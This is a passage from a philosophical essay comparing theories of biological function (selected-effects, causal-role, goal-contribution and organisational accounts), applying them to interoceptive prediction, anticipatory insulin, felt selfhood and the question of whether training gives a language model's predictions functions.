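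Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that causal-role accounts treat the heat a neuron produces the same as the signals it transmits. This overlooks Cummins's answer that a functional explanation is of little interest when there is little organisation to describe. A neuron's heat adds to the body's heat much as the warmth from the wall display's circuits adds to the room's, and neither involves much organisation. By contrast, a heater's forecast keeps a room warm only together with a sensor, a rule and a heating unit, none of which could do so alone. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, builds on this part of Cummins's account by tying functions to how a mechanism's parts are organised in space and time.

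But organisation doesn't exclude the tumour, whose mechanism for securing oxygen is as intricate as many healthy ones. Craver accepts functions of this kind because disease researchers need to describe what the parts of a harmful process contribute to it. Millikan's *Biofunctions* treats Cummins's functions and history-dependent functions as separate notions, both apparently useful in biology. If she is right, there is no problem with saying that a tumour's signals have a function in Cummins's sense. However, saying in that sense that a model is "for" control means only that its contribution helps explain how something stays under control.

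### Contributions to a goal

Goal-contribution accounts also define functions by present contributions, but they count only contributions to a system's goals. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, summarise Christopher Boorse's version: a part's function is the statistically normal contribution of parts of its type to the goals of a goal-directed system. In 2014 Garson, who otherwise defends a selected-effects theory, and Gualtiero Piccinini developed an improved version that also covers how much a part must contribute and when. On their account, a part malfunctions when it can't perform its function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations. So a heart that beats once a minute malfunctions even though it pumps some blood, because it pumps too little to keep its owner alive.

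In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Maley and Piccinini define functions as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms, and apply the definition to artefacts as well as organs. Dong and Piccinini list survival, development, reproduction and helping others as goals of organisms. The contribution has to be regular, which excludes lucky accidents. If a man with a headache goes out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys his office, saving people from bombs doesn't become a function of headaches.

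Regularity raises a problem that Piccinini (2021), in *Teleological Functions*, credits to Elselijn Kingma. A full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because a poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini answers that organisms have limited resources and must sometimes neglect one function to perform a more urgent one. The runner's muscles need the blood that digestion would use, so her stomach is working as it should. Similarly, if an animal's body holds back insulin while it flees a predator, its glucose may rise above the usual range without any malfunction in the glucose predictor.

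Piccinini also thinks that goals explain something about repair that causal roles can't. *Function Drives Structural Development* describes how blood vessels grow into a skin graft and restore its circulation. The new connections can raise the pressure too much, and the tissue then corrects this. Piccinini argues that the causal-role account can't treat the high pressure as something to correct, because on that account it is just one more effect. This isn't quite right, since relieving the pressure contributes to the tissue's capacity to restore a normal blood supply and the high pressure doesn't. But Cummins can say this only after somebody has chosen that capacity, whereas Piccinini holds that the organism's goals determine which capacity is relevant.

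### Where the goals come from

Cummins had criticised theories of this type in 1975. If a part's function is to help keep the organism in proper working order, the theory has to say what proper working order is. For an artefact, at least, it means being able to perform its functions, so the definition explains the functions of parts by assuming a function of the whole. A theorist can avoid this circularity by defining proper working order in terms of the survival of the species. Cummins replies that such a definition may pick out the effects that biologists call functions, but doesn't explain why they call them that. It can also pick out the wrong effects. If pigeons had plenty of food and no serious predators, flying might only waste their energy, but Cummins would still say that their wings have the function of enabling them to fly.

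Dong and Piccinini answer that populations must pursue the listed goals to continue existing, which is true whatever an investigator cares about. But a tumour likewise needs oxygen to continue existing. To exclude the tumour's signals, they have to say why the animal's survival, rather than the tumour's, sets the standard. They regard their account as largely compatible with the organisational account, on which an organism's self-maintenance sets the standard.

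In *Rethinking Functions*, their reply to critics on the same blog, Dong and Piccinini (2024) say that an artefact's function is its regular contribution to its users' goals, even if that contribution came about by accident. The electrician's misconnected unit therefore has the function of keeping the room warm as soon as it does so regularly, because the tenants want a warm room. It doesn't need to beat a rival first, as Garson's account would require. Because the unit has a function, it can also count as failing if it breaks, which the disturbance tests couldn't establish.

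The standard changes with the users, though. If the tenants move out and the next one wants to store apples there at 4 °C, a unit that keeps the room at 20 °C works against its user's goal. It seems to lose its function, and if it then burns out, nothing has malfunctioned. This result is natural for a tool but would be stranger for a part of an animal, which is one reason to base biological goals on something other than anybody's wishes.

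On this account, a new biological trait also has a function as soon as it appears. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, Dong and Piccinini say that digesting that sugar is the trait's function from the start. In *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi answer that mutations usually modify a trait that already has a function. When a fold first appeared in a patch of light-sensitive cells, the folded patch inherited the function of detecting light. Sensing the light's direction was at first a lucky side effect, and became a function once selection had favoured it.

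Dong and Piccinini reply with the example of bacteria that receive a gene for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria, and so gain a useful trait without selection in their own lineage. In a comment on the reply, Hundertmark points out that the gene may have been selected elsewhere, so a selected-effects theorist can still appeal to its history, which makes the example weaker than that of the new mutation.

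### Parts that fail

A causal-role theorist has trouble saying that a broken part still has its function. Cummins holds that a thing has a function in a system only if it can perform it there. A heart in cardiac arrest can't pump, so pumping isn't its function while the arrest lasts. Cummins allows that people sometimes speak differently, as when they say a safety device is for preventing accidents though it can't prevent any, but they are then referring to somebody's intentions. He sets intentions aside because brains and organisms have no designers. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies work, and that it isn't the one Cummins defined.

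Brandon Conley proposes a remedy that requires neither selection nor goals. As Dong and Piccinini describe it, a broken part fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A heater's forecasting program with a dead sensor is faulty because the programs in other heaters of the same model still regulate their rooms. But the result depends on which systems count as similar. If the electrician's unit stops working, it has failed compared with units in heaters, but compared with units in wall displays it had already been failing all winter, because it informed nobody.

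Comparison with similar parts also gives the wrong result if most of them are broken. Hundertmark and colleagues raise this objection to goal-contribution accounts, using a problem that Neander described in 1983. If pneumonia spread until most lungs could no longer supply oxygen, supplying it would stop being a regular contribution of lungs. On these accounts, it would then no longer be their function, so the diseased lungs would not be malfunctioning. Illness elsewhere in the body could also remove a part's function. If an epidemic left people too ill to benefit from their eyes, the eyes would lose their function even though they still turned light into signals perfectly.

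Dong and Piccinini reply that a part's function is what it does when it contributes to the organism's goals. A lung that contributed during the epidemic would do so by supplying oxygen, so that remains its function. The same condition covers sperm, which have the function of fertilising eggs although at most one in about 300 million succeeds. A sperm that contributes to reproduction almost always does so by fertilising an egg. The condition also seems to exclude the heart's sound, which Hundertmark and colleagues had contrasted with the sperm, because most hearts that keep somebody alive do so by pumping and very few do so by being audible to a doctor.

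Dong and Piccinini also suggest that a contribution is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. Hundertmark comments that selection is then inescapable after all. That is true, but the condition requires only that selection be possible. Selection could act on a contribution that first appeared yesterday, so the condition doesn't make functions depend on the past.

His other comment is harder to answer. If no part of a given type has to perform the activity, a womb would have the function of releasing eggs, since doing so would contribute to reproduction. If some parts must perform it, the epidemic is again a problem, because it might leave no healthy lungs. Dong and Piccinini say one should observe well-functioning parts under appropriate conditions, which exclude pandemics. But an observer needs to know what lungs are for before she can pick out the well-functioning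 ones.

She could look at lungs from before the epidemic, which is why Hundertmark and colleagues propose counting past contributions. But this doesn't by itself require past selection. A record of what most lungs did during the previous century would be enough, even if no lung had ever competed with another. An engineer could use the same kind of record to tell that a predictive model had stopped doing its job, without knowing why anybody had installed it.

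Hundertmark and colleagues end with a compromise they call blueprint functions. A part's blueprint function is what it would contribute to the system's capacities if the system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what "fully functional" and "natural" mean, but the part itself need not have been selected. If an animal's brain built a new glucose predictor without any selection, the predictor could still have the function of keeping glucose in range, and would retain that function after an injury. Swampman's predictor would not have this function, because no past selection determines what a fully functional Swampman would be.

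## Self-maintenance and the model of one's own body

Hundertmark and colleagues need past selection to define a fully functional body. The organisational account would instead define it by how a living body keeps itself going now. If this succeeds, it also provides a reason, missing from Cummins's account, to give the body priority over the circuit that computes a prediction.

### Parts that help to maintain themselves

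Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use a candle flame as an example. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises the wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. Burning needs all of this, so the flame persists partly because of its own effects. Mossio and colleagues call such circular dependence closure. They think it justifies two ways of talking that usually seem to require a designer. We can explain why the burning continues by citing its effects, and we can say that the flame must stay hot, since otherwise it will go out.

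They don't assign functions to the parts of a flame, though, because its chemical reactions all contribute in the same way, by producing one flame. A living cell divides the work. Its membrane keeps the right molecules inside, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. The cell itself makes both. Mossio and colleagues call a system differentiated if it produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. On their account, a part has a function in a system if and only if

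- the part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation,
- that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part, and
- the system is differentiated.

A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps nutrients to the body's tissues, including its own muscle, and would soon die if it stopped. Its pumping therefore helps explain why it is still there, though not how it first formed. This explanation fits Wright's idea that a thing is there because of what it does, and it doesn't appeal to earlier hearts.

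Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. The electrician's misconnected unit seems useful in the same sense, because it warms the room but the room didn't build it and doesn't repair it. Someone could enlarge the system to include the tenants, who might replace the unit's fuse because they like the warmth. Mossio and colleagues think their account can probably be extended to artefacts, but they leave that for later work.

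The account also needs a criterion for dysfunction. According to Mossio and colleagues, a part is dysfunctional if the organism still produces and maintains it but it no longer makes its contribution. They also say that a part which has lost its old use had a function but no longer has one. A stopped heart and a vestigial part both contribute nothing, so the account needs another way to tell them apart. Mossio and colleagues use the idea of a regime of self-maintenance, which is one of the ways a member of a class of organisms can stay alive. The rest of a human body depends on the heart's pumping in every such regime, so a stopped heart is dysfunctional. But a person who goes blind can find other ways of getting food and moving about, and so shift to a regime that doesn't need working eyes.

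An injured glucose predictor could change its status in the same way. Just after the injury, the animal's other organs still work as if the predictor were sending its signals, so the predictor is failing. If the animal later settles into small, frequent meals that need no anticipation, no other part of its body depends on the predictor any more, and the account seems to imply that the predictor has lost its function. A selected-effects theorist would say it is still malfunctioning.

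### Norms as limits

Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, also base functions on the organisation of the whole system. They object to treating an organism's norms as separate from its causal organisation and derived from its history. For them, a norm is a limit on what a part can do without disrupting the system's global organisation.

One of their arguments is that selection presupposes norms, because it favours a mutation only if the mutation is useful to the organism, and "useful" already implies that something is good for the organism. But a selected-effects theorist can avoid the word by saying that animals with the mutation left more offspring. García-Valdecasas and Deacon's regress argument failed for much the same reason.

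Mossio and colleagues repeat a second argument, that defining functions by selection history makes them epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects. If Davidson's organs have functions and Swampman's don't, having a function makes no difference to how an organ works. Selected-effects theorists can accept this, as Garson's comparison with igneous rocks suggests. Whether it matters depends on what functions are meant to explain. Selection history can explain why animals have hearts, but it is a poor choice for a theorist who wants an organ's function to help explain what is happening in the animal now.

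Christensen and Bickhard's best argument is that the selected-effects account doesn't distinguish failures by how serious they are. On that account, a short-sighted monkey's eyes and a stopped heart both fail to do what selection favoured them for. But a stopped heart is almost always fatal, whereas a short-sighted monkey may do well if food is plentiful, or if it relies more on hearing and watches how its companions react to predators. To judge how serious a failure is, one has to know what the animal can still do in its present surroundings. Failures of glucose control also differ in this way. An animal that can't release insulin before its food reaches the blood may hardly notice, while one that can't release insulin at all will die without treatment. If the norm is a limit on what the body can tolerate, it accounts for both verdicts. A selected-effects theorist can reply that severity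 is a separate question from whether a part has failed, but then has to use present physiology to judge severity.

### Insulin before the sugar arrives

A simple calculation shows what an early release of insulin can do. Let g(t) be an animal's glucose above its resting level, in millimoles per litre, after t quarter-hours. Suppose that

g(t+1) = g(t) + s(t) − e(t) − ¼ × g(t−1)

where s(t) is the glucose that a meal adds and e(t) is the glucose that early insulin removes. The last term stands for the insulin that the pancreas releases once it detects raised glucose. This insulin takes a quarter of an hour to act, which is why the term refers to the previous step.

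If the meal adds 2 units in each of the first two steps and there is no early insulin, glucose climbs to 4 above its resting level and then falls to 3.5, 2.5 and about 1.6. If the taste of the food triggers enough insulin to remove 0.5 in each of the first two steps, glucose peaks at 3, and every later value is also three quarters of what it was. Insulin removes the 4 units the meal added in both cases, but with the early response it removes some of them sooner. Summing the equation over the whole meal shows that the total of the g values falls from 16 to 12, so the animal's tissues are exposed to a quarter less excess glucose.

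If the food is sweet but contains no sugar, s is 0 and the early insulin lowers glucose to 1 below its resting level. Glucose then recovers because the pancreas releases less insulin than usual.

These numbers are invented, but many animals, including people, do release some insulin when they taste food. Physiologists call this the cephalic phase of insulin release, because it begins in the head. The brain signals to the pancreas through the vagus nerve within minutes of the first taste, before much sugar has reached the blood. In people the early release is small compared with the later release, and physiologists dispute its importance for controlling glucose after a meal.

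The early release doesn't show that the brain has a model of glucose either, because a fixed reflex that released the same dose at every sweet taste would produce all the numbers above. *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference* describes the theory of allostasis, on which the brain uses innate or learned knowledge of states such as glucose levels to predict future ones and prevent deviations. An animal that learned to release insulin at a flavour that had always been followed by sugar, but not at another flavour, would provide better evidence of such prediction. Even then, as *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* points out, anyone who claims that allostasis and active inference are the same computation has to specify the model, the prediction errors and their precision, not just show that the two have a similar structure.

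Even if the early release does depend on a prediction, the small size of the human response matters on the selected-effects account. If the response has never changed glucose enough to affect survival, it might be a by-product of nerve signals that prepare the gut for food. Lowering the glucose peak would then be a side effect rather than a function, like the noise the heart makes.

For Cummins, the size of the benefit to ancestors is irrelevant. The prediction's function is to lower the peak from 4 to 3 when we are explaining the body's capacity to limit the rise in glucose, and to be right when we are explaining the brain's capacity to track glucose. His definition doesn't rank these functions.

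The organisational account gives the reason Seth needs for putting the body first when he says that prediction is "geared towards" regulation. A lower glucose peak helps keep the body in working order, and the body feeds and repairs the neurons that make the prediction. The circuit that computes the prediction can't feed or repair itself, so it isn't a self-maintaining system, and its accuracy counts only as a contribution to the body that maintains it. Accuracy still matters, because in the sweetener example the animal's glucose goes wrong as a result of an inaccurate prediction.

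The accounts can also have different implications for the same animal. Suppose a keeper feeds a dog for years on sweetened food without sugar, and supplies its calories in food with no taste that the dog associates with sugar. The dog now releases early insulin only when doing so is harmful. A selected-effects theorist can say that the predictor still has the function of keeping glucose in range, and is failing only because the keeper has changed the dog's surroundings. On the organisational account, the predictor is dysfunctional, because the dog's body still maintains it but no longer benefits from it, even though no part of the dog is damaged. Mossio and colleagues could reply that what counts as self-maintenance depends on the environment, and that the predictor has no function in this one. Calling the predictor dysfunctional or functionless seems less natural than saying that it works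 properly and the problem is the food.

### Too many functions

Garson objects that the organisational account is too liberal. If a thing had a function whenever it helped to keep itself in existence, many harmful or trivial things would have functions. A tumour that signals for new blood vessels is a test case, because its signals bring it oxygen, which keeps the signalling cells alive.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) had already considered cancer in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, where they distinguish two versions of the account. Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin hold, roughly, that a trait has a function if its effects lead to the trait's own reproduction. This version may imply that cancerous traits have functions, since they promote themselves. Saborido and colleagues defend the other version, which requires a trait to contribute to maintaining the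 whole organism. The tumour's signals have no function in the organism on this version, because they help to destroy it.

The tumour might itself be the relevant system, since it maintains itself for a time and some tumours contain cells that do different jobs. If it is differentiated enough to qualify, its signals have a function for the tumour, just as a tapeworm's hooks have a function for the tapeworm and not for its host. This seems acceptable, because a doctor who says the signals aren't supposed to be there is speaking about the patient, and on the organisational account they have no function for the patient.

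Contributions that do help the organism are more troublesome. Mossio and colleagues say that making a noise might be a secondary function of the heart, since the noise can help a doctor keep the patient alive, and the patient's body then keeps the heart going. Supporting glasses may likewise be a secondary function of the nose. They distinguish these from primary functions, which belong to the most basic regime of self-maintenance that produces the part. Warming and moistening air is the nose's primary function because a nose contributes in this way even where nobody wears glasses. They also expect primary functions usually to coincide with selected effects, because the more basic ways of staying alive are probably older, so selection has had longer to act on them.

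This distinction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The heart's noise, the standard example of an effect that is not a function, becomes one here. Mossio and colleagues also say that a contribution can be a function however rare it is. An animal with a defective predictor that keeps forecasting low glucose might overeat, become fat, and for that reason survive a famine that kills its neighbours. During the famine, the false forecasts keep the animal alive while it maintains the predictor. By the three conditions, forecasting wrongly then seems to be a secondary function of the predictor. Excluding lucky effects from "for control" requires a further condition, such as Dong and Piccinini's requirement that the contribution be regular.

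### Traits that benefit only offspring

The account also seems to allow too few functions. Semen doesn't help maintain the animal that produces it, and neither do the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too early, although these calls save goslings. If a goose calls because she predicts that a gosling would fall, her prediction contributes nothing to her own survival, so on this account it appears to have no function. The same would be true of whatever makes a male funnel-web spider leave his den to find a mate.

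Craig Delancey responded by giving two definitions of function, one for traits that sustain themselves within an organism and one for traits that lead to new traits of the same type in another organism. Saborido and colleagues wanted a single definition, so they proposed that parent and offspring together form an "encompassing system", whose organisation maintains itself beyond one lifetime. Semen contributes to this system and is also produced by it.

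Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, use donkeys to argue that this reply gives up what made the account distinctive. A donkey's semen may help to produce a foal, but the foal doesn't maintain that semen. At best, it grows up and produces its own. The effects of semen explain its presence only in the sense that this donkey has semen because earlier donkeys' semen produced offspring, which is a historical explanation of the kind selected-effects theorists give. The only alternative Artiga and Martínez see is to treat all the semen in a line of donkeys as one scattered object that maintains itself, an idea they call outlandish.

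They then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts have also helped to maintain the line of donkeys, which has produced new hearts. If membership of a line determines the function of semen, they see no principled reason why it shouldn't determine the function of a heart.

In their reply, *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) accept that their account is etiological in Wright's broad sense, since it explains why a part is there by its effects, but they deny that it looks backwards. They argue that any description of such a circle has to ignore time. In a real animal, the heart at one moment supports the lungs at the next, and the lungs then support the heart at a third moment, not the first. To say that heart and lungs maintain each other, one has to treat the heart at the first and third moments as the same heart. Mossio and Saborido treat the semen of different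 generations in the same way, by picking out a pattern that recurs along an unbroken chain of dependence. They say that this description makes no use of who descended from whom, so the encompassing system is not a lineage.

The reply shows that even ordinary closure needs some repetition, but not that the two cases are alike. The heart is one continuous piece of muscle from the first moment to the third, whereas a donkey's semen and its son's are physically separate. The abstract pattern contains no dates, but a new reproductive trait becomes part of it only after at least one generation has completed the circle, so Artiga and Martínez seem right that history matters for such traits.

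For anticipatory insulin, the history may be very short. An animal that kept its glucose in range yesterday has maintained the neurons that make today's prediction. So even if the organisational account requires a history, Swampman could acquire enough of one within a day or so, without offspring or competition between synapses.

### Which account the feeling of being a body needs

Seth and Tsakiris explain embodied selfhood in terms of interoception, the perception of the body from within. Unlike a prediction about a cup, which can include how its far side would look, a prediction about blood pressure has no far side to represent. If what matters is whether the pressure stays in range, the accompanying experience will plausibly be of how well or badly things are going, which would make it unlike the experience of an object. It may also be stable simply because the body is regulated around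 a set point, which changes less than the body does.

*Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* describes the anatomy behind this. Areas of the cortex that control the organs issue predictions about them, which reflexes in the body follow as set points. The same areas also send predictions to other regions that receive signals from the organs. The predictions sent to the reflexes act as commands. Those sent to the other regions act as forecasts if these regions use them to anticipate incoming signals, as active inference implies. A prediction sent along both routes would then both direct the organs and describe them, so regulation and accurate representation need not be alternatives, even for set points.

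Seth and Tsakiris need some account of function if they are to base felt selfhood on what interoceptive prediction is for. Closer To Truth's *Seth's "Beast Machine" Theory* presents prediction as having evolved to regulate the body's internal state. That selection history may well explain why animals make such predictions, but it is doubtful that it explains why a person feels like a body now. If the feeling required predictions that had been selected for regulation, Swampman, Davidson's chance duplicate, would lack it, although his brain and body would be doing exactly what Davidson's did. Seth and Tsakiris could accept this, but they would then have to explain why an experience depends on its selection history when a coincidence can produce the same physical result.

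A causal-role account applies to Swampman as soon as he exists. But it also applies to heaters, and a heated room presumably has no experience. Seth and Tsakiris present perception as growing out of a biological imperative to maintain physiological integrity, so they need a form of regulation connected to being alive.

On the organisational account, an interoceptive prediction is for regulation because it helps to maintain the body that maintains it, regardless of who is observing or what happened to the body's ancestors. Seth comes especially close to this account in the abstract of a talk, where he describes consciousness as emerging from systems that "care intrinsically about their own existence". Mossio and colleagues say that a self-maintaining system's activity is intrinsically relevant to the system, because the system would cease to exist without it. Selection could not supply this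 intrinsic concern, because selection depends on what happened to other animals.

But something can be relevant to a system's existence without the system caring about it. A bacterium's membrane is as relevant to its existence as blood pressure is to a person's, and Mossio and colleagues' conditions don't require either organism to feel anything. So Seth and Tsakiris can use the organisational account to identify which predictions belong to living regulation, but they need something else to explain why some of that regulation comes with a feeling of being a body.

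### Regulation in dreamless sleep

Regulation without felt selfhood occurs in humans as well as bacteria. Cea observes that a person's nervous system keeps anticipating and adjusting the state of the body during dreamless sleep. In *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026), he uses this to argue that Seth and Tsakiris's theory conflates two kinds of instrumental interoceptive inference, one unconscious and one conscious.

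The argument applies equally to all three accounts of function. A sleeping woman's predictions of her blood pressure have the same evolutionary history as when she is awake. They still help keep the pressure in range, and her body still depends on them and maintains them. If she has no experience of being a body while she sleeps, then predictions that have the function of regulating the body are not sufficient for that experience.

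Seth and Tsakiris could answer that they never meant to explain why a person is conscious at all. On this reading, control-oriented prediction explains what being a body feels like once a person is conscious, and sleep removes the consciousness without changing the function. This answer saves the theory from the example, but they could then no longer say that a system has felt selfhood because its predictions serve to keep it alive. A critic might also doubt that dreamless sleep is completely without experience.

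Cea suggests that conscious regulation differs from regulation in dreamless sleep in how the brain makes its predictions. Conscious inference might adjust the precision of interoceptive prediction errors in real time to suit the situation, and use a model of oneself that extends into the future and covers what would happen under different actions. For example, a climber who feels breathless might give more weight to the signals from her lungs than she would on level ground, and foresee that she will recover if she rests and get worse if she goes on. Cea proposes that regulation in dreamless sleep would be more rigid and would lack this kind of self-model.

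The proposal is a hypothesis that future experiments will have to test, and each of its parts could turn out to occur without consciousness, since a control program can also weigh its sensors differently in different conditions and compare several possible futures. Still, the proposal suggests that conscious predictions might have a narrower function than regulation in general. If they are for choosing between actions that no reflex covers, such as resting and climbing on, one can ask again whether that function comes from selection, present contribution or self-maintenance. The climber's choice to rest helps keep her alive, so it can count as functional on the organisational account. So could a choice that her ancestors never had to make.

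### Living regulation and artificial consciousness

In his 2025 paper on artificial consciousness, Seth uses the link between life and prediction to defend a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, and thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. He had already written in the Nautilus essay that consciousness has more to do with being alive than with being intelligent.

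A robot can regulate itself without being alive, so this view needs an account of how a robot's self-regulation differs from an organism's. Shea's toy robot keeps running by driving to its charger. Its position register helps the robot persist, and if a flat battery would erase the register's contents, reaching the charger also helps preserve them, which makes a small circle of the kind Mossio and colleagues describe. But the robot doesn't make or repair its registers, motors or wheels, whereas an organism builds and replaces most of its working parts, including the cells that do its predicting.

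The difference is partly one of degree, because an organism also needs things it can't make, such as oxygen and vitamins. The difference also doesn't depend on carbon or cells. A machine that produced and repaired its own differentiated parts, and whose predictions helped it keep doing so, would satisfy all three of Mossio and colleagues' conditions. This gives one definite meaning to Seth's idea of AI becoming more life-like. By Cea's argument, though, such a machine might still be unconscious, like a person in dreamless sleep.

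Godfrey-Smith's reply to Seth raises a different difficulty with the example of a male spider, who acts against his own survival when he leaves his den to mate. On the organisational account, whatever drives him out has a function only in a system that includes his offspring. If he feels an urge to go, that urge is as much a part of being a living body as hunger is, but the reason he feels it can't be that it helps keep him alive.

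## What training selects a language model to do

Unlike a spider's body, a language model doesn't maintain itself. It neither makes nor repairs its weights or the computers it runs on, so on the organisational account its predictions have no function, unless its owners count as part of the system. The selected-effects account gives more reason to think they have one, because training gave the weights their present values. But training can give a model functions in this sense only if it is a kind of selection, and in some ways it doesn't look like one.

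### One set of weights and no rivals

Gradient descent, the algorithm that fits the weights, repeats a simple step:

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

θ is the weights and L is the loss, the penalty for bad predictions. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets how far the weights move at each step. The algorithm calculates the gradient at the current weights and moves them in the opposite direction, rather than trying several sets of weights and keeping the best.

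Training adjusts a single set of weights that has no competitors, so it seems to fail Garson's condition that functions come from a population whose members depend on a common resource. Gradient descent may be more like a potter shaping clay, or like Hebb's rule, which Garson thinks strengthens connections without selecting any of them.

However, there may be competition between tokens inside the model. Its probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so one token can become more probable only if others become less so. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares a simple form of reinforcement learning with evolution. The learner picks responses at random and gives those that succeed more weight in later choices. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and each round triples the weight of one and leaves the other unchanged. The favored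 response's share rises from 50% to 75% and then to 90%. Two kinds of animal that start out equally common would go through the same shares if each animal of one kind left three offspring and each of the other kind left one.

In this comparison, possible outputs compete, like the caged animal's running, jumping and lever-pulling. Parts of the network can compete too. Suppose a network has to predict a quantity that is always 1. It adds two internal signals, with strengths 1 and 0.5, each multiplied by its own weight. Both weights start at 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal's strength and to the remaining error, so the stronger signal's weight grows twice as fast. Growth stops when no error remains, at weights of 0.8 and 0.4. On its own, the weaker signal would have reached a weight of 2. The stronger signal has removed most of the error that would have made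 the weaker signal's weight grow, much as one synapse on a muscle fibre leaves less of the fibre for others.

The weaker signal hasn't disappeared, so the signals differ in growth but not yet in survival. But many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A connection that never lowers the loss then fades towards zero, and other connections stay strong because they help lower it. This is close to what Garson calls differential retention.

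Shea's account requires only that producing an outcome contributed, through learning, to a system's disposition to produce it, with no need for rivals. Pre-training doesn't obviously meet even this condition. If a text continues with "cold" and the model gave "cold" a one-in-a-million chance, the update makes "cold" more probable, even though the model would almost never have produced it. Because the text supplies the right answer, this looks more like instruction than selection. When training uses rewards, by contrast, the model has to produce an output before a reward can reinforce it.

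The training text shows which word came next but not how to work that out. A mechanism for doing so has to develop from what is already in the network, and it persists because it lowers the loss. Pre-training may therefore instruct a model's outputs while selecting among its inner workings. Such selection is enough for a theory that assigns functions to internal states.

Developers also select among models by training several versions and keeping the one that does best in tests. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), think design choices give AI systems at least as much of a selection history as other artefacts have. But a developer who keeps a whole model keeps everything in it, useful or not, so this kind of selection reveals little about what a particular internal state is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière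 rely mainly on training, which they regard as selection through learning.

### Copies and accidental duplicates

When training ends, a company may copy the weights to thousands of machines. No copy has been through training itself, but each has its weights because training gave the original those values. The copies therefore share the original's functions, just as a zebra's stripes share the function of its ancestors' stripes. The same is true of the two copies in a hall, one behind the display and one that sets the boiler. A selected-effects theorist can't say that only the boiler's copy predicts for the sake of control, unless something has happened since the copying to distinguish them.

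Training directly adjusts the network's weights, not its activations, the patterns of numbers it produces while processing a text. A sentence nobody has written before may produce an activation with no selection history of its own. Its function would have to be derived, like that of a new pattern on an octopus's skin.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a counterpart of Swampman, the Swamp LLM (large language model). A developer fills an untrained network with random numbers that, by coincidence, match the weights of a fully trained chatbot. The network would answer every question as the chatbot does. But on their view its internal states have no functions and represent nothing, because no history of selection makes some of its outputs successes and others failures.

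In their other case, a network goes through pre-training only but happens to end up with the same weights as the chatbot, which went through both pre-training and post-training. If pre-training can confer functions, this network's states have those functions, but they lack any that the chatbot's states acquired in post-training. Suppose post-training had selected one of the chatbot's states for keeping a hall warm. The same state in the duplicate would not have that function, and an engineer would have to look up the training records to find the difference, because no test of the two networks could show it.

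The difference might not last. Coelho Mollo and Millière think even a brief period of further training would begin to give a Swamp LLM functions. A company that found the accidental network, compared it with others and kept it would also be selecting it, though only as a whole.

### Two formulas and a cold hall

If training can confer functions, the next thing to find out is which effects it favours, and this depends on the quantity it changes the weights to improve. In pre-training that quantity is the loss L(θ) for a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers it:

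−∇L(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term of the sum is a small push that makes one token of the text more probable. In reward training, the model receives a prompt x and produces a response y of its own, which then earns a reward R(y). The aim is to raise the average reward J(θ) over the responses the model would produce. The direction that raises it fastest is the policy gradient ("policy" is the usual word for a system's way of choosing its actions):

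∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) × Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where E is the average over the model's responses.

The sums have the same form, but in pre-training the tokens come from a fixed text, so no update can reward an output for its effect on later text. In reward training, the model generates the tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for those that follow. The reward for the finished response scales the update for every token in it. On average, a token therefore becomes more probable if the responses that contain it receive more reward than others, so training can reinforce an early token for its effect on later text.

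Pre-training favours internal states for their later usefulness. The model can use the activations at one token when it predicts later tokens, and the training updates take this use into account. However, an activation can only help the model predict the later text, because the model can't change that text.

For example, suppose that in the pre-training texts the phrase "By evening the hall will be" continues with "cold" 70% of the time and with "warm" otherwise. If p is the model's probability for "cold", its average loss at this point is

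−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives "cold" a probability p of 0.7. It is about 0.76 at p = 0.9 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Individual texts still change the model when p is 0.7. A text with "cold" raises the model's internal score for "cold" by an amount proportional to 0.3, and a text with "warm" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. These changes cancel out on average because "cold" appears in 70% of the texts and "warm" in 30%. A Swamp LLM that started at 0.7 would stay close to it because training would correct departures in either direction, much as natural selection maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations.

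Now suppose that developers give the model the same phrase, and a program shuts the hall's outside door whenever the model outputs "warm". The hall becomes warm if the door is shut and stays cold otherwise. The reward is 1 for a warm hall and 0 for a cold one, so the average reward is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of "cold". The average reward is highest when p is 0. At p = 0.7, pre-training would not change the weights, but reward training would still lower p.

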